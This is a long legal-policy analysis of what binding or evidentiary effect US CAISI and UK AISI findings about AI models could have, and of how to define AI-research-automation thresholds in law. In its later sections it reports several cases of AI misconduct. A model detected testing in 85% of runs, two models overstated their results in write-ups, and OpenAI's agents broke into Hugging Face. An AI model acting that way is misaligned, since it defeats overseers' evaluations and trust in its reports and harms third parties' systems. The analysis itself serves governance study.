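The health secretary can stop an A or B grade but cannot order the panel to award one, and the Supreme Court saw no constitutional problem with that. If the Commerce Secretary had the same power over CAISI's findings, its effect would depend on how Congress wrote the law. If a developer could use its model until CAISI found it dangerous, blocking a finding could only make the outcome more permissive. If the developer had to wait for CAISI to find the model safe, blocking a finding could only make the outcome stricter. Congress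 could also let the Secretary reverse findings in either direction.

The one-year delay that insurers get before they must cover a new screening test would be too long for AI, because a model that does AI research might have produced its successor by then. Congress could probably shorten the delay to days, or let a finding take effect at once and allow the Secretary to suspend it. But the Court relied on the Secretary's chance to act before a grade became binding, so a statute that allowed only later review would likely face a lawsuit.

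### Findings as evidence in a lawsuit

A nonbinding finding can still help someone win damages. To use it as evidence, they must first get past the rule against hearsay, which generally stops a party from using a statement made outside court to prove that what it says is true. The exception for public records, Federal Rule of Evidence 803(8), admits "factual findings from a legally authorized investigation" in civil cases unless the other side shows that the source or the circumstances make them untrustworthy.

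The Supreme Court read that exception broadly in *Beech Aircraft v. Rainey* (1988). A Navy training aircraft had crashed in Alabama, killing the instructor and her student. Their spouses sued the manufacturer and a related company that serviced the aircraft, blaming a loss of engine power. A Navy investigator had concluded that the most probable cause was pilot error, although he could not rule out an engine problem. The spouses argued that this was an opinion, not a factual finding.

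All nine justices agreed that the jury could hear the investigator's conclusion. Such a conclusion is admissible if it rests on a factual investigation and is trustworthy. The justices saw no clear line between fact and opinion, and a party that disagrees with an official conclusion can challenge it in front of the jury. The government's finding helped the manufacturer, and a favourable CAISI report on a developer's safeguards could help the developer in the same way.

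A CAISI finding that a model can do AI research would involve a good deal of judgement, but under *Beech* that alone would not make it inadmissible. The developer might argue that a voluntary test is not an "investigation". That argument looks weak because NIST has statutory authority to study AI systems, but courts seem to have had no occasion to decide it.

The developer would do better to attack the finding's trustworthiness. The rule's drafters suggested considering how promptly officials investigated, how skilled they were, whether they held a hearing, and whether they had a motive to reach a particular result. CAISI would do well on skill and speed, but it does not hold hearings where a developer can question its testers. A developer could also look for evidence of political pressure, especially if the finding followed a public quarrel with the administration.

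Whether a court admits a finding also depends on who reached it. In *Smith v. Isuzu Motors* (1998), a vehicle rollover case, a federal appeals court excluded memoranda by staff at the highway safety agency because they expressed the staff's views and the agency had not adopted them. A CAISI tester's email could be excluded for the same reason, but a report approved by the center's director would be much less likely to be.

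Congress has barred the use of the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports and NIST's reports on building collapses in suits for damages. It does not appear to have done the same for CAISI's findings, so a CAISI finding about an AI model could be used in such a suit.

A plaintiff may struggle to get the testers to testify, because Commerce Department rules require employees to obtain permission before testifying about their official work. The plaintiff may therefore have to rely on the written report alone, and the jury might never see any classified parts. State courts have their own rules of evidence, and California's have no equivalent of the federal provision on investigative findings, which could matter because many AI companies are based there.

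### Showing that the harm was foreseeable

A plaintiff can also use a finding to show what the developer knew. If CAISI sent the company a report in March and an accident happened in June, the report is evidence that the company had a warning. The hearsay rule does not apply to that use, because the plaintiff is not relying on the report to prove that the model had the ability. Even a staff email that the court would otherwise exclude might be admissible for this purpose.

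In a negligence case, the plaintiff generally has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care against a foreseeable risk, and that this failure caused the harm. A government warning makes it much harder for the developer to argue that the risk was unforeseeable. If the developer read the warning and did nothing, a jury might also award punitive damages, which are meant to punish especially reckless behaviour.

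But the harm must usually be of the kind that made the conduct careless. Suppose CAISI warned that a model could break into hospital computers, the developer released it without safeguards, and someone used it to do that. The warning would help an injured plaintiff because it described the danger that caused the injury. A warning that a model could do the work of AI researchers would be less useful, because it describes no injury.

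The plaintiff would have to fill in the steps between the finding and the harm. Perhaps the model designed a successor, the developer's staff no longer understood the work well enough to notice a flaw, and the successor damaged customers' systems. The plaintiff's expert could explain why this was foreseeable, but the developer's expert would call it speculation. The plaintiff would have a much stronger case if CAISI had also reported that the staff could not follow the model's research, or that the model had introduced flaws they missed. Findings would therefore be more useful later if testers described the danger as well as the ability.

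The tobacco companies raised the prospect of lawsuits when they challenged the EPA's report. The Fourth Circuit answered that no statute imposed penalties for ignoring the report's recommendations, so the fear of liability did not make the report reviewable. A developer in the same position could not get a court to set aside a damaging finding in advance. It would have to wait until a plaintiff used the finding, then persuade the judge to exclude it or the jury to disbelieve it.

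### The worked case

In the worked case, CAISI finds that a company's unreleased model can do all the work of the company's researchers. This finding would have no direct legal effect under federal regulation. The company could disagree and carry on, unless it had promised otherwise in its testing agreement with CAISI. It also couldn't get a court to declare the finding wrong, because under *Bennett* there would be no final agency action to review.

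The finding could become evidence in a lawsuit, though perhaps not for years, because a plaintiff would need to show an injury and link it to the company's automated research. A state attorney general might have a case sooner. Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from using their models internally. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million.

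Suppose the company's plan promised to tighten security once a model could do its researchers' work, and the company did nothing. CAISI's finding could help California's attorney general show that the company had broken its plan, if the attorney general learned of the finding and the court admitted it. This is the most promising use of the finding under present law, but the company writes the plan, chooses the thresholds, and can change them if it publishes its reasons.

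No official, including the Commerce Secretary, would have to act on the finding or respond to it. If a regulator of cars or medical devices ignored a relevant CAISI finding, a court might overturn its decision. But no federal agency regulates a company's internal AI research, so there would be no such decision for a court to overturn.

The finding also would not trigger duties under another federal law. The dioxin listing had legal effect because workplace safety officials already regulated chemicals and could refer to the list in their rules. Someone would first need similar power to regulate automated research. A state legislature could supply it by requiring stronger security, or a pause, whenever CAISI made such a finding about a company in the state. Courts in some states object to laws that automatically adopt another body's future decisions, so a cautious legislature would have a state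 official confirm each finding.

CAISI could not order the company to stop. Only Congress could give it that power, not NIST's director or the Commerce Secretary. Even then, under *Braidwood*, a properly appointed officer would have to issue the order. If the Senate had not confirmed that officer, the Commerce Secretary or another Senate-confirmed superior would need to be able to overrule the order.

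## What effect a finding has under present UK law

An AISI finding has no more direct legal force than one from CAISI, and only Parliament could change that. But AISI, unlike a regulator, is not legally separate from the ministers it advises. British courts are also more willing than American ones to review official reports that don't order anyone to do anything.

### A unit inside a department

AISI's staff are civil servants in the Cabinet Office. The institute cannot own property or sign a contract in its own name, and a developer that wanted to take it to court would have to sue the government.

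In the leading case on officials who act for ministers, *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), a food company challenged the wartime Ministry of Works' takeover of its London factory. An official had made the decision, and the company argued that the minister should have considered it personally. The Court of Appeal held that a responsible official can decide for a minister, because ministers have too many duties to perform them all in person. The decision is then legally the minister's, and the minister answers to Parliament for it.

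If Parliament let AISI's minister suspend a dangerous model, a senior official at the institute could therefore probably sign the order. But courts make exceptions for some very serious powers. In 2020 the Supreme Court quashed Gerry Adams's convictions for trying to escape from internment in the 1970s because a junior minister had approved his detention, when the law required the Northern Ireland Secretary to do so personally. A judge might take the same view of a power to stop a major company's research, unless the Act made clear that officials could use it.

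AISI's minister currently has no power to make findings binding, so has none to share with AISI, and cannot create one. In 1610 James I asked his senior judges whether he could ban new buildings in London, and the making of starch from wheat, by proclamation. In the *Case of Proclamations*, they answered that the king could not create a new offence and had only the powers that the law allowed him. The same rule applies to modern ministers, who need a statute before they can impose a duty on a company.

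Ministers can still ask developers not to release a system. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, tells developers that "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system", but a developer that ignored him would break no law.

Ministers also do not need a statute for most things that a private person may do, such as hiring scientists, signing agreements and publishing opinions. These powers are enough to run AISI and to test a model when its developer agrees. They do not let AISI's staff enter a developer's offices without permission to examine a model, because English courts have held since 1765 that officials need legal authority to enter private property. Narayan told Parliament on 12 October that the government had spent several weeks working with AI companies and Washington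 to keep AISI's access to models before release (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). The government would have had less need to negotiate if it had a legal right of access.

### What a minister could do with a finding

In a speech the same day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised to use "every power at our disposal". Few of those powers have much to do with AI research. When a peer asked in February how well cyber security law dealt with AI, Lloyd of Effra (2026) replied for the government in *Artificial Intelligence* that data protection, competition, equality and online safety law already applied to AI systems. None of these lets a minister stop a company from using a model because of what the model can do, though three other laws come closer.

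Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, a minister can call in a deal for review on reasonable suspicion that someone is gaining control of a company or asset and that this may endanger national security. To block the deal or attach conditions, the minister must be satisfied, on the balance of probabilities, that it creates such a risk, and must reasonably consider doing so necessary and proportionate. Assets include software and technical know-how, and assets abroad can count if their owners use them to supply customers in the UK. The first deal the government blocked under the Act, in 2022, was a licence that would have let a Chinese company use the University of Manchester's vision-sensing technology.

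An AISI finding could matter a great deal in such a case, because it might show why a particular buyer should not get a model's weights. But the danger has to come from the change of control, and a company that trains a dangerous model and keeps it has not taken control of anything that belonged to someone else.

Under the Export Control Act 2002, the government can require a licence to send listed goods, software or technology abroad, and deliberately evading the controls can lead to up to ten years in prison. Ministers can extend the list by order, as they did in 2024 for some quantum computers and advanced chip technology, so they could probably add model weights. They can also tell an exporter that an unlisted item needs a licence because it may end up in a weapons programme. Evidence from AISI that a model helps people design weapons would support either step. Unlike the US, Britain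 does not generally treat showing technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. British controls also would not cover weights that an American company keeps in California.

The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 is much broader. In an emergency, the government can make regulations that do almost anything an Act of Parliament could do, including banning an activity or confiscating property. The emergency must be happening or about to happen, and must threaten serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or to national security through war or terrorism. Damage to human welfare counts only if it involves particular harms, such as deaths or disruption to supplies of energy, food or money. The need for the regulations must also be urgent, other laws must be inadequate or too slow, and the regulations must be proportionate.

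An emergency can begin abroad, so the government could respond to one caused by a foreign model, but the regulations apply only in the United Kingdom. Both Houses of Parliament have to approve the regulations within a week of receiving them, and they lapse after 30 days unless the government makes new ones. The maximum prison sentence for breaking them is three months. The government did not use this power even during the Covid-19 pandemic. A minister who wanted to use it against automated AI research would have to explain how the research was about to cause deaths or cut off the electricity supply, and a finding about research ability would not show that.

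Ministers also have some commercial leverage, because the Procurement Act 2023 lets them bar a supplier from public contracts if it threatens national security. An American developer might care about losing the British government as a customer, though probably less than about falling behind its rivals.

### The October amendment

The government is seeking further powers over AI through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which it introduced on 12 November 2025, according to UK Parliament's *Explanatory Notes* (2025). The bill updates 2018 rules that protect the computer networks behind essential services such as power, water and hospitals. The government told the Lords on 14 July that the bill would extend those rules to large data centres, companies that manage other organisations' IT, and companies that control large flows of electricity to smart appliances, according to Westminster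 Brief.

It was unclear whether the bill covered AI developers. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) lists amendments tabled by 14 August, including one from Baroness Kidron that would add "an AI product or service" to the definition of a digital service. She wanted to find out whether the definition already included chatbots.

In his October statement, Narayan said ministers were considering how the bill could deal with AI cyber risks and loss of control, meaning AI systems that escape human oversight. One idea was to have organisations report near misses. The government tabled a new clause on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the clause's purpose as finding out how AI cyber incidents happen and preventing repeats.

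Critics think the clause goes much further. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, writes that it would give the government "very broad discretion" to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and make developers test their own models. Ministers could impose sanctions on a company that refused. Smith's account is compatible with the government's description, since investigators usually have to inspect a system to learn why it failed. But a power to inspect only after an incident would be far narrower than one ministers could use whenever they were worried, and AISI's findings would be most useful before anything goes wrong.

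Smith argues that the clause could reach developers through their customers. If an energy company or a data centre used an AI model, the developer could become a "critical supplier" under the bill. As introduced, the bill let a regulator designate a company only if it directly supplied the provider of an essential or digital service, and if a failure in its systems could disrupt that service badly enough to affect the economy or daily life. The developer of a model that balances the electricity grid might well qualify, but the developer of a chatbot that drafts the energy company's letters should not. It is also doubtful whether a developer directly supplies an open-weight model that the energy company downloads itself.

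The clause's effect on foreign developers would depend on their staff, assets and business in Britain. The bill's ordinary fines for serious breaches go up to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. If the same scale applied to AI developers, a company with a London office would have to take the fines seriously. American courts generally refuse to enforce other countries' penalties, so an American company with no staff or assets in Britain could refuse to pay, though it would put its British business at some risk.

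AISI has a clear role in the government's plans but does not yet have one in law. In Narayan's statement, AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's adviser on computer security, on how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm. The statement does not propose any legal powers for AISI. The 2018 rules let a regulator appoint someone else to carry out an inspection, and AISI would be an obvious choice for testing a model. It would then report its conclusions to the regulator, who would decide what to do about them.

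The clause was still a proposal on 24 October, when Smith expected Parliament to debate it the following Monday. In mid-November Byrne's committee still listed the lack of a statutory power to access models as a gap, so ministers evidently could not use the clause by then. Passing the bill would not be enough, because the government plans, according to Telecompaper, to consult the industry and then make secondary legislation, the detailed regulations that ministers write under an Act.

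Smith's strongest complaint is about scrutiny. The government added the clause at the last stage when peers could make substantial changes. By then, according to UK Parliament, the Commons had passed the bill on 16 June, and the Lords committees on the constitution and on delegated powers had both reported on it in July. The Commons would have to agree to the clause before it became law, but MPs often deal with Lords amendments in a short debate. Parliament would also see the regulations, though it normally has to accept or reject regulations as a whole.

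Smith also worries that companies will withhold models from Britain. Research by the Centre for the Governance of AI found that, compared with the US, companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. The October clause could add to the UK delays if developers had to wait for a British test, though it cannot have caused the delays in that research.

A separate part of the bill would let ministers give directions to regulated organisations to protect national security. A government amendment listed by UK Parliament in August would describe these directions as being for "particular circumstances involving a risk to national security interests". Large data centres would be regulated organisations, so this might be the most useful power in the bill against a model running in Britain. But it is meant for threats to network security, and a model that only does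 research in a data centre may not pose such a threat.

Outsiders might not learn of such a direction. Hansard (2026) records a complaint by the Conservative MP Ben Spencer, who had asked in February whether some part of Parliament could examine directions even when ministers redacted them. The minister said yes, but in a letter nine days later described laying copies before Parliament only as the government's "default position".

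### How advice about Huawei became law

In August the government suggested another addition to the bill, a possible ban on essential services buying from risky suppliers (Woollacott, 2026, *UK gov floats new essential services measures in Cyber Security and Resilience*). Britain has already taken a similar step against Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, and the NCSC's technical advice was central to that decision.

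In January 2020, on the NCSC's advice, the government said that phone companies should keep Huawei out of the core of their 5G networks and limit it to 35% of the rest. That May the United States restricted Huawei's access to chips made with American technology. The NCSC concluded that it could no longer be confident in equipment built with replacement parts. In July the government announced that phone companies would have to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment by the end of the year and remove what they had by the end of 2027.

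Companies began planning for this before they had any legal duty to comply. The Telecommunications (Security) Act, passed in November 2021, lets a minister restrict the use of a supplier's equipment when this is necessary for national security and proportionate. Ministers issued binding directions to 35 telecoms companies in October 2022, more than two years after the NCSC changed its advice.

The Huawei case supports the view that findings can bind in practice, because the NCSC never had the power to ban anything and its advice still reshaped the telecoms industry. AISI could have similar influence over which AI models British hospitals and power companies buy. But the government's directions bound the phone companies, while Huawei remained free to make its equipment and sell it elsewhere. Similarly, if buying from an AI developer were banned, the developer would lose some customers, but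 the ban would not restrict its research.

### Expert advice that ministers or the NHS must follow

Parliament and ministers have sometimes required public bodies to follow experts' advice. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) assesses whether medicines are worth their cost to the health service in England. When it recommends a medicine in a technology appraisal, regulations require the health service to start paying for it, usually within three months. NICE started in 1999, but these recommendations were only advice until 2002.

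NICE's clinical guidelines, which advise doctors on how to treat particular conditions, are not binding, but health bodies cannot ignore them. In 2014 a woman about to have treatment that might make her infertile challenged her local health body's policy of not paying to freeze patients' eggs. A NICE guideline supported egg freezing. The High Court held that the health body could depart from the guideline for a good reason, but not merely because it disagreed with NICE about the science.

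Vaccination policy is an unusual case in which expert recommendations can bind a minister. Since 2009, regulations have required the health secretary to carry out certain recommendations of the Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation, as far as reasonably practicable. The duty covers national vaccination programmes in England and applies only if the committee has found the vaccine cost-effective. The health secretary must also have asked for the recommendation, and so can avoid the duty by not asking.

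A similar rule for AISI might require a minister to restrict a model if the minister asked AISI whether the model had passed a defined threshold and AISI found that it had. Parliament could make this rule without first making AISI a regulator or a separate legal body. The rule would also avoid the American argument about who may appoint officers, because British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament for giving too much power to experts.

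Ministers were able to use regulations to give legal force to advice from NICE and the vaccination committee because earlier Acts had given them authority over the health service. They have no comparable authority over AI developers. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill might give them some, and regulations under it could perhaps attach duties to an AISI finding. But those regulations would have to keep to the bill's purposes of protecting networks and essential services.

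### Challenging a finding in court

A developer could ask the High Court to review an AISI finding, and would have a better chance of a hearing than against CAISI. English judicial review does not strictly require final agency action. In *R v Panel on Take-overs and Mergers, ex parte Datafin* (1987), a company challenged a decision by the City of London's Takeover Panel, which wrote and applied the rules for company takeovers. The panel had no statutory power of its own at the time, but the Court of Appeal held that it could review the panel because the panel performed a public function and bodies with legal powers backed up its decisions.

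The Fourth Circuit gave almost the opposite answer when tobacco companies complained of "de facto regulation". If British ministers regularly used their powers to enforce AISI's conclusions, the institute's practical influence would strengthen a developer's argument for judicial review. Without that influence, a judge might still refuse to hear a dispute over a scientific report.

Winning would be harder. The company in *Datafin* lost because the panel had not acted unreasonably. A court reviewing AISI would ask whether it had acted fairly and rationally and had understood the law, and would largely defer to its scientists on technical questions.

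The best ground would probably be unfairness. In *Re Pergamon Press* (1971), the directors of a publishing company refused to answer government inspectors' questions without promises about how the inspectors would treat them. The Court of Appeal accepted that the inspectors' report would not decide anyone's legal rights. But because the report could ruin reputations or lead to prosecutions, the inspectors had to tell those they might criticise roughly what the allegations were and let them respond. They did not have to run the inquiry like a trial or agree to all the directors' demands.

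AISI has no statutory inspectors, but the reasoning also applies to a published report that criticises a named company. A careful institute would show the developer the main evidence against it and allow reasonable time to reply, which could be short if the danger was urgent. AISI would have less need to do this for a private note to a minister, though the minister would normally have to hear from the developer before using the note to impose a restriction.

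The courts can also review a minister's decision to reject a finding. In 2006 the Parliamentary Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government departments, found that official leaflets had misled people about how safe their company pensions were. The work and pensions secretary rejected the finding. In *R (Bradley) v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2008), the Court of Appeal held that ministers need not accept the ombudsman's findings, but need a rational reason for rejecting them, beyond preferring their own view. It ruled that this rejection was irrational. A minister would have more freedom to disagree with AISI, because Parliament has not given it the job of investigating anyone, but a minister with a relevant power would still be unwise to dismiss its tests without an explanation.

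### A finding as evidence

English civil courts are generally willing to read an official expert's report. In 2011 a passenger died when a vintage Tiger Moth plane crashed in Dorset, and his family sued the pilot. They relied on a report by the government's Air Accidents Investigation Branch. The pilot asked the court to exclude the report, citing an old rule that one court's conclusions are not evidence in another case.

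In *Rogers v Hoyle* (2014), the Court of Appeal held that the rule did not apply, because the investigators were experts who had examined the crash. The judge could consider the facts in the report and the investigators' opinions, and decide how much weight to give them. The airlines' international association intervened because it was concerned that using reports in this way would make people less willing to help investigators. The court did not think this justified excluding the report, but the same concern applies to developers that volunteer their models for testing.

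An AISI report would probably be admissible for the same reasons. Most civil cases in England have no jury, so the argument would be about how much the judge should rely on the report. A judge might give it little weight if AISI did not explain its methods or the developer had no chance to answer. If the report contained secrets, the Justice and Security Act 2013 might allow the judge to consider them in a closed hearing, with a security-cleared lawyer representing the developer's interests.

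The claimant would still have to prove that the developer's carelessness caused a foreseeable injury, as in an American negligence case. English courts award punitive damages much more rarely than American courts do, so a developer that ignored a warning would usually risk liability only for the harm it caused.

### The worked case

Suppose AISI, rather than CAISI, tests the American company's unreleased model and finds that it can do all the work of the company's researchers. AISI reports this to the company and to British ministers. The company would break no British law by carrying on, unless it had agreed otherwise in a contract with the government.

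No minister could stop it with the powers described above. Nobody is buying the company or acquiring its model, and nothing is leaving Britain. Emergency powers would require an imminent harm, which the finding does not describe, and regulations made in London would not bind researchers in California.

The October clause might help a little if the company's older models were already important to British power stations or hospitals. Regulators could then treat the company as a critical supplier and perhaps demand information about its systems. Whether they could demand access to a model that no British service used would depend on the final wording of the clause and its regulations. A power to inspect would be much weaker than the shutdown power Sobel proposed. However, that shutdown power applied to data centres as Britain's network security rules define them, and the definition would probably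 not include a data centre in California.

It would also be hard to force a minister to act on a finding. Human rights law requires public authorities to take reasonable steps within their powers when they know of a real and immediate risk to someone's life. A finding about research ability does not identify such a risk, and the minister has few relevant powers. The most practical step would be to pass the finding to the US government.

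If the company did its research in London, where Google DeepMind does much of its own, ministers could at least control exports of the model weights. They would still have no ready power to stop the research, but Parliament could create one quickly. It passed the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act in one day, 12 April 2025, because the Chinese owner of British Steel was preparing to close the country's last two working blast furnaces. The Act let the business secretary give British Steel orders and take control of its works if it refused.

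## Whether an AI research automation threshold is definite enough for law

Parliament can pass an emergency law in a day, but its drafters would still have to decide what a model must be able to do before the law applies to it. Loose wording may let a developer win on appeal, while an exact figure may cover the wrong models. AISI's 29 November letter to the Prime Minister is the most prominent official statement so far about AI doing AI research, but it does not set a threshold.

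### AISI's letter to the Prime Minister

In the four-page letter, the directors of the AI Security Institute, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote that AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they said "recursive" self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without people, "has come a lot closer in recent months". Their main conclusion was that, on the current course, AI could become more capable faster than people learn to oversee and control it, though they "remain highly uncertain". They said more firmly that there was no reliable evidence that today's safety techniques would be good enough for much more capable systems.

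ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a post on a German blog, gives the fullest account of the figures behind the letter:

- Each OpenAI researcher directs almost six eight-hour days of work by AI agents for every day of their own, up from half a day at the start of the year. The agents finish nearly half of the research tasks that take several hours without human help.
- Anthropic's models lead 26% of the company's research and development while people only supervise. In February the share was below 1%.
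- METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, estimates from internal data that models now improve about twice as fast as before.

These figures support a warning about a trend well, but they come mostly from the companies. AISI's directors did not say what share of research or speed of progress would be too much, or declare that any model had crossed a threshold. A regulator that wanted to restrict a model would find useful evidence in the letter but would have to draw its own conclusion.

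AISI also found that in 85% of its test runs, OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, detected that it was being tested, although the testers had tried to disguise this. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, a score below a threshold is weak evidence that the model's capability is below it.

Andy Burnham read out the directors' conclusion on 30 November to the Liaison Committee, made up mainly of the chairs of other Commons committees. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out the rest of his response. He had AISI publish the letter and announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. He wants other countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI while Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027. Its four guardrails would be human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public benefit. AISI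 will publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

The four-page letter has had a great deal of influence, but no developer has a new legal duty because of it. Burnham only asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with testing. A prime minister can set up a committee because something has come "a lot closer", but a court would want to know exactly where the threshold is.

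### Needing people and using them

The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published the same day, defines the automation of AI research as companies' growing delegation of research work to AI. It uses "recursive self-improvement" only for full automation, where "no human intervention is needed".

A legislature could use delegation of research to AI as a threshold only if it specified how much work must be delegated. Full automation is a much clearer threshold, but a government that waited for it might have no time left to act. According to AISI, companies have not reached full automation, because people there still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

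The word "needed" would matter a lot in court. OpenAI announced in *Building standards for the next phase of AI* (September 2026) that it was building an automated AI researcher and "finding ways for people to remain part of the self-improvement loop". If a law applied only when no person took part, OpenAI could avoid it by having people give token approvals, as it could under ControlAI's bill. If the law applied when no person was *needed*, those approvals would make no difference, but the regulator would have to prove what would happen if everyone stopped helping, which nobody can observe until a company tries it.

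### What the companies' thresholds leave open

Companies have been writing thresholds of this kind for years, and OpenAI has just announced that one of its models crossed one. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on two models released on 17 November, has a section on AI self-improvement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as having "determined" that Astra meets its High threshold for self-improvement and that Sol does not. Mowshowitz praises the company for admitting this but doubts that its extra monitoring would be enough if it mattered most. OpenAI called Astra the first such model it had deployed *externally*, so it is unclear whether it had already used another one internally.

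The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, sets two thresholds for AI research automation, High and Critical. A model reaches High if its impact is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with those researchers' 2024 baseline. Critical is the higher threshold and means fully automated AI research. OpenAI would recognise it by either a "superhuman" research agent or a pace of progress, sustained for several months, at which a generational improvement in its models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

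Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as it stood in 2025, also had two levels. A model reached the lower level if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic", and the higher level if it caused a "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Anthropic explained this acceleration as fitting two years of progress, at the average rate from 2018 to 2024, into one year. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and described the danger more broadly, as AI that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. The new wording has fewer numbers, and "top-tier" is at least as open to dispute as "entry-level".

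| Threshold | Contested term | What the lawyers would argue about |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | "impact" | Whether to count code written, hours saved or better models |
| OpenAI, High | "mid-career" and "highly performant" | Which engineer to use for the comparison |
| OpenAI, High | 2024 baseline | How productive researchers were then, which nobody can now test |
| OpenAI, Critical | "superhuman" | Better than a typical researcher, the best one, or a whole team |
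| OpenAI, Critical | generational improvement | What counts as a generation, since OpenAI names its own models |
| Anthropic, lower level | "fully automate" | Whether one task in a hundred that still needs a person is enough to escape |
| Anthropic, lower level | "entry-level" | Whether the job stays the same once AI does the routine parts |
| Anthropic, higher level | "effective scaling" | How to combine more chips and better methods in one figure |
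| Anthropic, 2026 version | "dramatically accelerate" | How much faster is dramatic, and faster than what |

Even the terms with numbers in them are hard to apply. Anthropic's 2025 test was two years' progress in one, measured against the average pace for 2018 to 2024. METR estimates that models now improve about twice as fast as they did before AI helped so much, which is a different baseline. The two may also have measured progress differently. A regulator's lawyer would say the threshold had been reached in substance, and Anthropic's lawyer could reasonably dispute that.

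OpenAI's own figures raise a similar problem, because the word "impact" fits two readings of them. If every researcher directs almost six days of agents' work each day, one might think that each has had the equivalent of an assistant for months. OpenAI could reply that hours of agents' work measure effort, much of which may be wasted.

The thresholds can still be useful to the companies, which wrote them to guide their own decisions and can ask a colleague what they meant. The companies can also change them. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August, after its agents broke into Hugging Face. The test for High may therefore no longer be the one from 2025. A regulator enforcing a company's plan, as California's attorney general can, might have to argue with that company over what its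 vague wording means.

### Two tests from October

A legislature could rely on test results instead of asking about hypothetical engineers. Two studies published in October 2026 show that it would have to choose the test carefully.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured how well models choose experiments. They set eight open-ended AI research tasks and recruited 24 human experts to attempt them. Each model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, but the same coding agent always ran the experiments, so a model could not gain an advantage by programming better. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task, so it would need about 43 hours of computer time where the best expert needed 100. The researchers found that this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.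 If the trend was smooth, AI matched the best experts around the middle of 2026.

Epoch AI, a research group, got a much less impressive result in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. If the human method had cut the cost of training by 20%, for example, the models' methods would have cut it by 3% and 0.4%. Both models also overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the human method, so their results are weak evidence of an ability to invent one.

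The main results concern different models, so they don't strictly contradict each other. But one model could easily do well on TasteVal and badly on Epoch's test. Suppose researchers want to know why a model loses old skills as it learns new ones, and they have six possible causes in mind. A model that is good at choosing experiments finds an experiment that rules out four of them at once, which saves a lot of computing power. Inventing a new training method is more like thinking of a seventh cause that nobody listed. A model could be excellent at choosing experiments and poor at inventing methods, or it might waste most of its computing power and still have one brilliant idea.

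The human baselines also differed. TasteVal's experts attempted tasks set for a study, while Epoch compared its models with a method that people had developed as real research and that was good enough to attract attention. It isn't surprising that Epoch's standard was harder to meet.

Later models have not settled the matter. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch gave six models some of its own staff's work and that none met the standard it expects of an employee. Epoch tested work at a research group, which is different from building models at OpenAI. Still, Astra has reached OpenAI's High threshold but not Epoch's employee standard, and both judgements could be correct.

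### Perplexity and a speed limit

Some of the companies' leaders would prefer a single measure that every developer could use. On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would move as people became more confident in the safeguards. According to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI also disclosed that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety. OpenAI did not say where the limits would fall or how a developer would pass the check.

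Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity as the yardstick, and OpenAI would use it alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. The model reads a passage piece by piece and gives a probability to each possible next piece. If p₁ is the probability it gave to the first piece that actually came next, p₂ to the second, and so on through N pieces, then:

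perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

A model that always gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. At one in two, its perplexity is 2. Lower scores mean better prediction, which has generally come with broader ability as companies have trained larger models.

A lawyer would like the formula because two honest testers with the same model and text should get the same answer. But someone would have to choose the text, and a model already trained on it would get a lower score than its ability warranted. Companies also divide text into pieces differently, so regulators would have to convert scores to a common unit, such as the average per character.

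Jared Kaplan of Anthropic raised more basic objections on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that a perplexity limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from rewards for success. Such training can make a model much better at research without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company at its perplexity limit could then keep improving its AI researcher while staying within the rules.

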